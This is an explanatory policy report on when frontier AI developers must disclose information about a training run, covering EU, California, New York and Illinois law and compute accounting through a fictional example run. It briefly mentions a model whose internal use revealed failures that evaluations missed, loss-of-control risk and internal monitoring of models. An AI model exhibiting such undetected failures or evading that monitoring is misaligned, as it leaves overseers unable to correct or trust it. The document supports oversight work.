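# Training run reports: what AI developers should disclose at each stage of a frontier model's life

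## What a training run report is and how a frontier model is made

A training run report is a document in which an AI developer tells a government, an outside evaluator or the public about one model at a set point in its life. The model is normally a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A complete series of reports on one model would start before training and continue until the developer withdraws the model, covering training, the months when only the developer's own staff use the model, and the period after public release. Each point at which a report is due is called a milestone.

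The only familiar report in that series is the model report, which developers publish at release, often under the title "system card" or "model card". By then the developer has chosen the data, spent most of the computing budget and, in many cases, started using the model internally. With reports at earlier milestones, outsiders would learn about those choices while there was still time to change them.

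### From plan to retirement

A developer starts a frontier model by setting a budget. It decides how many parameters the model will have (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts), how many tokens of data it will learn from (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), and how many chips will train it and for how long. These choices determine the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). To estimate how capable a model the budget will produce, developers first train much smaller models and extrapolate from the results, using regularities known as scaling laws. Meanwhile, other staff collect and clean the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that this cleaning can also remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge, so developers make a decision that affects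 safety before the model's training begins.

Then comes pre-training, the first and usually largest stage. The model guesses the next token in its training data, over and over, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the guesses better. The same experts put the length of this stage at weeks or months and the hardware at tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Engineers follow progress through the pre-training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text that they kept out of training. For n such tokens, where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, p₂ to the second and so on:

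loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Lower loss is better, and some developers report the same quantity as log-perplexity. Loss is a good way to tell whether a run is going to plan, but not how dangerous the model is. For example, nobody can tell from a drop from 1.39 to 1.35 whether the model can now write working malware. To find out, someone has to test a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model part-way through training.

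Pre-training yields a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, as judged by human preferences or automatic checks, such as whether code runs or a sum is right. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so post-training has no natural end date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* increasingly attributes capability gains since January 2025 to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. A training run report that covered only pre-training would therefore miss a growing share of what the finished model can do.

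Tests on the model may show that it has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. For example, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

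A developer who wants to go ahead with such a model can make a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) applies the idea earlier, during training, and calls for structured safety documentation to be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It acknowledges that full safety cases are still an "aspirational north star".

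A developer's own staff start using a model before its release, and sometimes the model is never released. This internal use can reveal things that tests do not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and the company paused access. An outsider with only the evaluation results would have had a more favorable view of the model than the staff did.

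At release, the developer makes the model available to customers or the public, usually as part of a system, meaning the model plus a chat interface, filters, web access and other software. For example, ChatGPT is a system that uses the model GPT-5. A model is closed-weight if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and open-weight if anyone can download them. After release, the developer keeps fine-tuning the model and attaching new tools and data, so the version in use six months later may differ a good deal from the one in the model report. At retirement, the developer withdraws access. This has little effect on an open-weight model, since nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

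Companies sometimes divide a model's life into fewer stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides it into research, internal deployment and external deployment. This division is sensible for deciding which safeguards to switch on, but it is too coarse for reporting because "research" includes the plan, the pre-training run and most of the reinforcement learning.

### The example run

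The example run below is entirely fictional. Its dates and numbers make the milestones easier to compare.

| Feature | Example run |
|---|---|
| Active parameters | 1 trillion |
| Training tokens | 50 trillion |
| Chips | 100,000 |
| Pre-training | 1 March to 9 June 2027 |
| Reinforcement learning | until 31 July 2027 |
| Internal use | from 1 July 2027 |
| Release | 1 October 2027 |

A model's active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token, which in many large models are only part of the network. A common rule of thumb puts pre-training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. Here that gives 6 × 10¹² × (5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, before any reinforcement learning. The chips run for 100 days, or 240 million chip-hours.

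Internal use starts a month before reinforcement learning ends, so throughout July staff are working with a model that is still changing. A test result from July 1 may no longer hold on July 31. Stages overlap like this in practice, so whoever sets the milestones has to tie them to events, such as the first day of staff use, and cannot assume that one stage is over when the next begins.

### What outsiders learn, and when

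The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes "a large information asymmetry" between those who develop frontier systems and those who oversee or use them. Until recently, hardly anyone but the developer knew what it was training, on what data and with what early results. Belfield's *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) notes that states used to first learn of a powerful new model from the company's blog post. For the example run, that post would appear 214 days after training began and 92 days after staff started using the model.

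Developers can make some of the most serious decisions in AI development during such a gap. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI made both decisions before the models concerned reached the public, and people outside the company learned of them because it chose to publish.

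Late news about a model matters partly because the model can do harm before release. The UK government pointed out that a high-risk model may leak, be stolen, or cause damage during internal deployment. Belfield notes that advance notice of when training will finish also lets outside evaluators plan their work, and lets government cybersecurity teams, schools and retraining services prepare.

Belfield's best argument is that early reports can be checked. If a developer states its dates, compute, dataset size and expected capability in advance, the four figures should be consistent with each other under scaling laws. If they aren't, an overseer has a reason to ask questions. After training, anyone with the early report can also compare the plan with what the company did. A release document doesn't allow this comparison, because the developer writes it after the results are in.

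One objection is that reporting would burden companies. Belfield answers that they already have every item on the list. This resolves the concern about paperwork, but companies may still be unwilling to hand the items over, and they may stop looking for problems once they have to report what they find.

### Frameworks, incident reports and audits

Three other kinds of document cover some of the same ground, and people mix them up with training run reports.

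A company safety framework contains the company's rules for all its frontier models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, sets out the sources OpenAI uses in its risk assessments and the kinds of harm it estimates, including cyber offence and loss of control. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, finds that such policies typically schedule tests during training as well as before and after deployment. A framework can therefore commit a company to testing checkpoints, while a training run report would give the date and score of a test on a particular checkpoint.

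An incident report covers an event, such as a theft of weights or an AI system causing substantial harm or coming close to it. The UK government suggested that incident reports give the start and end dates, the people affected, the models involved and how the company could have avoided the incident. An incident report is due after such an event, but a training run report is due at its milestone and is informative even when nothing has gone wrong.

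A developer writes a training run report about its own model, whereas an audit is an examination of the developer by outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, announces something close to an audit, in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will assess the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with a secure on-site environment and rules on conflicts of interest. A set of dated training run reports would give auditors useful material to examine.

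### Where the idea came from

The term "training run report" goes back at least to mid-2023, when the policy researchers Mulani and Whittlestone suggested a voluntary pilot scheme in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. OpenAI had just released GPT-4 without disclosing its training compute, and public information about how companies build such models was getting scarcer. Each report would give the results of capability evaluations and the compute used. Developers would send increasingly full versions to a small government office before training, periodically during it, and before and after deployment.

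That same week, three companies had promised the UK government early access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone gave three reasons why reports were still needed. Developers can run evaluations that the government lacks the skill or staff to run. Some facts, such as the number of chips, can't be learned by using a model. The strongest reason is that a report can arrive before there is a finished model to try.

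They also wanted the reports early, ideally at least a month before training and a month before deployment. For the example run, the first report would be due by 1 February 2027. The second would be due by 1 September if "deployment" means release, or by 1 June, eight days before pre-training ends, if it includes internal use.

The first official version of staged reporting came in October 2023. Days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government published its paper on emerging safety processes and separated information about a company's general practices from information about a particular model. It split the second kind into stages:

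- Before training, the developer describes the model and its data, states the most compute it plans to use, and justifies why the run does not pose unacceptable risk, with evidence from smaller models.
- During training, it sends updates at each evaluation checkpoint, including any dangerous capabilities and whether it had expected them.
- At deployment, it gives the full account to the government and a version without the sensitive details to the public.

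Mulani and Whittlestone had asked for facts that would help a government prepare. Under the government's version, developers would also have to justify the decision to train at all. But officials presented the paper as a "potential menu" and mandated none of it. The list also has no separate report for internal use, although elsewhere in the paper officials count internal use as a small-scale form of deployment.

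*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes who should receive each of three categories of information. Developers would report information on development and deployment, including current and upcoming training runs, only to governments. They would share information on risks and harms, and information on mitigations, with governments, other developers and independent experts. In cybersecurity, for example, they would disclose the locations of data centres only to the government but share the results of penetration tests more widely. To prevent free-riding, a developer would receive its competitors' safety information only if it contributed its own.

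The boundaries are blurry, as Kolt and colleagues concede, because a new alignment technique is both a safety measure and a commercial asset. They explain well why companies might resist reporting, citing lost trade secrets, damaged reputations, legal liability and the fear of disclosing alone while rivals keep quiet. A duty to report safety tests could even lead some developers to test less. The remedies Kolt and colleagues propose include legal safe harbours for companies that report, and upfront payments that companies recover gradually as they participate in good faith. They do not decide whether a report should be due a fixed number of days before deployment or when a model crosses a risk threshold.

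In May 2024 sixteen companies, among them Google, Meta, OpenAI and Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits them to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". A later clause commits them to share the details they cannot make public with trusted actors, such as their home governments. Belfield combines the two clauses, and the result looks a lot like a training run report with a milestone before training.

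That reading is fair, but most signatories have taken the text to require less. The only document the commitments say companies must publish is a safety framework, and companies have since published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and others, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute has since counted 20 organisations behind the commitments. For reports about a single model, the phrase "as appropriate" lets each company decide whether an early assessment is due and whether its government should see the details, so firm deadlines have had to come from legislation.

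## The reports governments already require, and when they fall due

Four laws now set deadlines for these reports: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Apart from incident reports, each law requires its fullest report when the developer releases a model. Only the EU requires any information about a particular model before or during its training. In 2024, a US federal agency proposed a rule that would have gone much further by requiring companies to report planned training runs every quarter, but the agency never finished it.

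### The European Union

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", meaning roughly that its failures or misuse could do harm on a large scale. The example run uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, thirty times the threshold, and passes the threshold on the fourth day of pre-training.

Under Article 52, the developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. In practice the second condition sets the deadline, because a company that has reserved 100,000 chips for 100 days already knows roughly how much compute it will use. The same reasoning appears in the Act's recitals, and in its July 2025 guidelines the Commission tells developers to estimate their compute before the main pre-training run. The notice for the example run is therefore due no later than 15 March 2027,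 and before training starts if the company fixed its budget by mid-February.

This notice is the earliest report on a specific model under any of the four laws, but it requires little detail. The developer has to show that the model meets the threshold, and may argue that it poses no systemic risk anyway. The developer doesn't have to give the end date of training, the size of the dataset or the model's expected capability. The Commission would need those figures to run Belfield's consistency check, so it can't do so from the notice alone.

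Developers of general-purpose models also keep technical documentation, whether or not the model passes the threshold. The European Commission supplies a form for it, and companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice commit to keeping the documentation up to date, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Businesses that build on the model receive part of the documentation. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sees all of it only if it asks.

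For models with systemic risk, the EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate the model and reduce its risks, but it sets no schedule for reports after the first notice. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, provides one. Signing is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign (Meta declined in July 2025) has to show compliance some other way.

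A signatory first needs a safety framework. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of the threshold notice and at least two weeks before the model reaches the market, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. If the example company has no earlier models and sends its notice on 15 March, it must confirm the framework by 12 April and give it to the AI Office by 19 April, seven weeks into pre-training. A company with earlier models will already have a framework on file.

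The framework covers the whole company, but two of its parts concern models that don't exist yet. One is a forecast of when the developer expects to have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built, with the assumptions behind the estimate. The developer may give this as a range of dates or a probability distribution. This forecast is the closest thing in EU practice to a warning about a dangerous capability before anyone has trained a model that has it.

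The other is a list of trigger points for "lighter-touch" tests over the model's life, which the developer can define by time, training compute, stage of development or who has access. Signatories therefore have to test along the way, and the AI Office can see in advance when they plan to do so. But the Code sets no deadline for reporting each result as it comes in. Developers can also choose late triggers. The examples in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework are the release of an updated model, which comes after training, and a reason to believe that a model's risks have changed, which may never arise during training.

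The main document is the Safety and Security Model Report, which covers the risks the developer identified, how it analysed them and what it did about them. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the report is due before the model is placed on the market. If the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit a shorter interim report at release and the full one up to 15 business days later. For the example run, that moves the full report's deadline from 1 October to 22 October 2027, three weeks after customers start using the model.

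Purely internal use generally doesn't count as placing a model on the market. So after the March notice, the EU may receive nothing more about this model for 200 days, while the company finishes pre-training, does all the reinforcement learning and starts using the model internally.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can now demand information and access, or order a recall. Article 101 also lets it fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act would postpone rules for high-risk AI systems but would not change the deadlines above.

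### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes operations the developer still intends to use, so the example company would be a frontier developer from the first day of the run. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

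A large developer publishes a framework that describes, among other things, its capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The developer reviews the framework every year and has 30 days to publish and justify any material change, and none of these dates depends on a training run.

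The transparency report covers a single model, and the developer must publish it by the time the model is deployed. A substantially modified version of an existing model also needs a new report. Smaller frontier developers only have to give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside involvement and the other steps they took under their framework. Developers can meet the requirement by publishing a system card that contains this information.

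"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, but not if the access is mainly for development or evaluation. So a company could use a model internally for a year without having to publish a report on it.

California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a separate summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The office keeps these summaries confidential. A developer that made no assessments would have nothing to summarise, but it would probably be in violation, because its framework has to describe how it assesses internal-use risk and it must comply with that framework. Developers have more freedom over how often they assess the risk and how much they write down.

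The timing is also loose because the quarterly schedule applies to the company as a whole rather than to each model. If the example company sends its summaries on 30 June and 30 September, and staff start using the new model on 1 July, the first summary that could cover it arrives 91 days later. The state would then learn of the model only one day before the public does.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one has to publish its basic transparency report but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

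### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), replaces the original text, which never took effect, with one very close to California's, so 2025 summaries of the act are out of date.

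Illinois followed in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, transparency report and quarterly summaries. It adds an annual independent audit and requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because no large developer will run a separate model for each state. The remaining differences between the states' laws are mostly about who is in charge.

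| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Recipient of internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Schedule other than quarterly | Developer decides | Office must agree | Agency must agree |
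| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The disclosure statement is the only one of these state duties that applies to development as such. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and contains nothing about any training run. A company could file it in January, start the largest run in history in February, and have no reason to update it. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

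New York's new office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if these would help safety and transparency, a power that could matter more than any of the state's current reporting rules. The office could plausibly use it to ask for a report before training or at checkpoints without waiting for the legislature, although a developer might well challenge so large an addition in court. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power.

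There is some doubt about when Illinois will require the transparency report. The Act requires the framework and the audit from 1 January 2028 but gives no date for the transparency report. Read literally, this means the duty would start in 2027 with the rest of the Act. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, puts it in 2028. One argument for that reading is that the report must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't require until 2028. The example run's release in October 2027 falls in the disputed year, but its developer would be writing the same report for California anyway, so the start date makes little practical difference.

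### How SB 53 is working

Of the three laws, only California's has a track record. Before it took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the state had no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

The first prominent dispute went much as that group predicted. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. The accusation doesn't establish a violation, but it illustrates how the law works. SB 53 doesn't list required tests, so a company's obligations depend on the commitments in its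 framework, and outsiders can compare those commitments with the release documents. They can do this only for published reports, so nobody outside government could have spotted a missing internal-use summary.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report and the fullest study so far, is more favourable. It describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the reasons for it, and government bodies check the claims. The report calls the law "a critical first step" and is largely a guide to decisions California still has to make, such as which companies to cover and how detailed the frameworks should be. It also finds that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, better information on serious incidents and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI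 research.

That last item matters for reporting dates because a company automating its own research would do so with models it uses internally, and the only planned report for that stage is a summary every three months. The Carnegie group is close to the subject, which is both a strength and a weakness. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries, and another has joined Anthropic, which has to send them.

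SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions of who and what the law covers. The department must consider whether developers can tell, before they start training, that the law will apply to them, and the EU's notice suggests they can.

Legislators have also begun proposing changes. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December 2026, because it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) covers a proposal to station independent auditors inside the companies. These are still bills, and SB 53's reporting dates stand as enacted.

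### The federal rule that almost asked first

The US government once planned to require developers to report training runs before they began. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to make companies report their ongoing or planned training of powerful models and how they protected it, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until Commerce set its own definition, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

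In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had used these powers to make leading developers report. In September the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs US export controls, proposed a rule requiring companies to notify it each quarter if they were carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned to start one within six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies.

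Under that schedule, the example company would have had to mention its March 2027 run in the notice due on 15 October 2026, if it had planned the run by then. That is four and a half months before training, compared with the one month that Mulani and Whittlestone had suggested. The bureau would have had time to ask questions, read the answers and ask again before training began. The notice was short and would not have been public, but the rule combined advance notice with a right to follow up, which no law in force does today.

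President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and three days later he told agencies to review whatever they had done under it. The comment period on the proposed rule had closed in October 2024, and no final rule followed. Critics had argued that the Defense Production Act was a poor basis for supervising AI companies, and the revocation showed how easily a president can undo a duty that rests on an executive order. The three state laws kept the figure of 10²⁶ operations but not the six months' notice.

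### Federal policy in 2026

There is still no federal statute requiring reports on training runs, and the order's replacement is voluntary. According to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026), by late July 2026 the government was close to settling a framework for reviewing advanced models before their public release. It was unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether companies could really refuse. A pre-release review starts only once there is a model to examine, so it would not cover the planning stage or most of training.

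At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes its four points, which centre on internal controls and independent audits. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an independent board committee review internal progress reports on the controls. Those reports could closely resemble training run reports, but they go to the company's own directors. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", though no enforcement mechanism has been announced.

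Federal policy could also weaken the state requirements. Duball notes that Congress has already tried to override state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Because Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse, a developer planning a 2027 run has to plan for state and EU laws.

### The example run under each law

The table assumes that the example company is a large frontier developer, does business in all four places, has signed the EU Code and has no earlier framework on file. It lists only what the company must send or publish, not internal tests or record-keeping.

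| Stage of the example run | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, to 28 February 2027 | Threshold notice, if the company fixed its budget by mid-February | Nothing on the run | Ownership and contact details only | Ownership and contact details only |
| Pre-training, 1 March to 9 June | Threshold notice by 15 March at the latest; company framework to the AI Office by 19 April | Nothing on the run | Nothing on the run | Nothing on the run |
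| Reinforcement learning, to 31 July | Nothing | Nothing until internal use | Nothing until internal use | Nothing until internal use |
| Internal use, from 1 July | Nothing | Risk summary every three months, possibly not until 30 September | Same as California | Same as California, though the start date is open to dispute |
| Release, 1 October | Model report by 1 October, or an interim report then and the full one by 22 October | Transparency report by 1 October | Transparency report by 1 October | Transparency report by 1 October, unless the duty starts only in 2028 |

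## The report before training starts

Before reporting a planned run, a developer has to work out whether it is large enough to qualify. The EU and the three states all decide this by training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that larger training runs have produced more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. It also recommends that regulators keep updating the thresholds and use other measures alongside them. Compute is a useful first measure because a developer can calculate it from a plan, before there is a model to test.

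### Two ways to count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods and let developers use either. One works from the design of the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, or four more. For the example run, the formula gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as calculated earlier.

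The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. For other models, the correct input is the number of active parameters. If the example model had 8 trillion parameters in total, using that total in the formula would give an answer eight times too high.

The other method works from the hardware:

compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another. Suppose each chip in the example run has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, close to the figure that the European Commission uses for Nvidia's H100, and that utilisation is 35%. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so:

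100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The two results agree here because the example is tidy, but *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* also found that the methods give similar estimates. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading developers, accepts both methods in its *Issue Brief* and considers the design formula more precise. The design formula is also better to use before training, because the developer has already chosen the parameters and tokens but has to guess utilisation from earlier runs. Changing that guess from 35% to 40% raises the hardware estimate by a seventh.

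In the EU notice, the compute estimate needs only two significant figures and a description of the method. It must be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore end up using 1.17 × 10²⁶, which is above the American threshold, and still be within the permitted error. The margin doesn't matter for the example run, which is far above every threshold. The Commission tells developers whose estimate falls below its own threshold to keep monitoring their compute and to notify it if the estimate later reaches that threshold.

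### What to include in the count

Both calculations above cover only pre-training. Most of the disputes are about everything else.

Reinforcement learning is the easiest case because the rules agree that its compute counts. California's definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, add the compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill from July, does the same, and the EU counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Suppose the example company uses half its chips for the 52 days of reinforcement learning after pre-training, at 20% utilisation because generating text uses chips less fully. That adds 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and brings the total to about 3.5 × 10²⁶.

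Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that the simple sum of pre-training and post-training compute becomes a worse guide to capability as post-training grows. If an operation of post-training continues to add more capability than one of pre-training, a future model could stay well under a compute threshold and still be far more capable than the models the threshold was meant to catch. A developer can partly address this by reporting pre-training and post-training compute separately.

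Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model generated, can take a lot of compute to produce. The European Commission counts this compute, including the compute used for samples the developer threw away, unless the data is publicly accessible. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. Suppose a model with 1 trillion active parameters generated 50 trillion tokens, and the developer kept 5 trillion of them for a dataset. Generating all 50 trillion would take about 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of the compute used for the example run's pre-training. California's definitions don't mention synthetic data, so a developer there could plausibly leave out all of this compute.

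In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model. New York's original act would have covered any model distilled from a frontier model, whatever its size, but the amended version dropped this test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). This leaves a gap, because a distilled model can gain much of the larger model's ability with a small fraction of the compute. A report on a distilled model should at least name the larger model it was trained from.

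Whether to count abandoned runs is more disputed. The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded branches because their weights don't end up in the final model. The Commission similarly leaves out exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data. The argument for counting them is that what a developer learns from its failures improves the final run. Safety is another reason to count them, because a branch abandoned after 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is still a stored frontier model that somebody could steal.

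The hardest case for a report due before training is a new model built on an old base. Suppose that in 2028 the example company gives its 2027 base model another 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning and sells the result under a new name. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life. A report tied to the start of pre-training would never be due, because no new pre-training run begins. Yet the new stage alone uses twice as much compute as the American threshold. The rule should also apply when a developer plans a large new stage of training on an existing base.

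*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for such questions. It objects to several of the Frontier Model Forum's recommendations, including the advice to leave out discarded branches and recomputation (repeating a calculation to save memory). The table compares its principles with current rules and proposals.

| Principle | How other rules compare |
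|---|---|
| Count all the costs and compute of a project | European Commission leaves out failed experiments, teacher models and recomputation; Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded branches and recomputation |
| Leave out existing open resources | The Commission leaves out public synthetic data, but counts the training of earlier models whose weights go into the new one |
| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | The Commission leaves out safety tests, but counts safety training because it changes the weights |
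| Allow reasonable estimates | The Commission allows an error of 30%; the Forum allows approximations that change the total by less than 5%; California's definitions give no margin |
| Require itemised reports | The EU notice needs one total and an account of the method |
| Use separate thresholds for cost and compute | New York's original act combined the two in one test; the current state laws have no threshold for the cost of a model |
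| Update thresholds and standards regularly | The Commission can adjust its threshold; the FRONTIER Act would require a review every two years but allow only increases |

Itemised reports would help most. In the example, a developer could forget to count reinforcement learning, report 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and still be within 30% of the true total. If the report listed each stage separately, the omission would be obvious. Itemising also makes the other disputes less important, because a reader who thinks abandoned runs should count can add them.

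The power to raise a threshold is useful if cheaper hardware brings harmless models within its scope. But if Epoch AI is right about post-training, regulators may need to lower the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would not let them do so.

None of this counts the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions, known as inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing threshold regimes imposes a duty based on it. In its example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ when the model can reason at length or try many times. That is below the thresholds in both Europe and America. Adding inference to the training total would be confusing, since the amount depends on what users do later. It makes more sense for developers to state how much inference each capability forecast assumes.

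### What the report contains

Belfield proposes eight items for a report before training, and the UK government's list adds evidence from smaller models. The table combines the two and shows what the example company might file on 1 February 2027, a month before training starts.

| Item | Entry for the example run |
|---|---|
| Dates | Pre-training 1 March to 9 June; reinforcement learning to 31 July; internal use from 1 July |
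| Compute | Pre-training 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP; reinforcement learning 4.5 × 10²⁵; ceiling 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Model and data | 1 trillion active parameters; 50 trillion tokens, 0.2% of them biological sequences |
| Expected capability | Completes 30% of the company's simulated network attacks (90% range: 15% to 55%); previous model 12%; capability threshold 50% |
| Evidence from smaller models | Four runs, the largest using 1% of the planned pre-training compute |
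| Tests during training | Every 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and before internal use |
| Evaluators | Internal team of 20; two outside groups, with three weeks in June and six weeks from 1 August |
| Cluster | One site owned by the company; 100,000 chips; 140 megawatts from gas turbines and the grid |
| Security | Level 3 on RAND's five-level scale |

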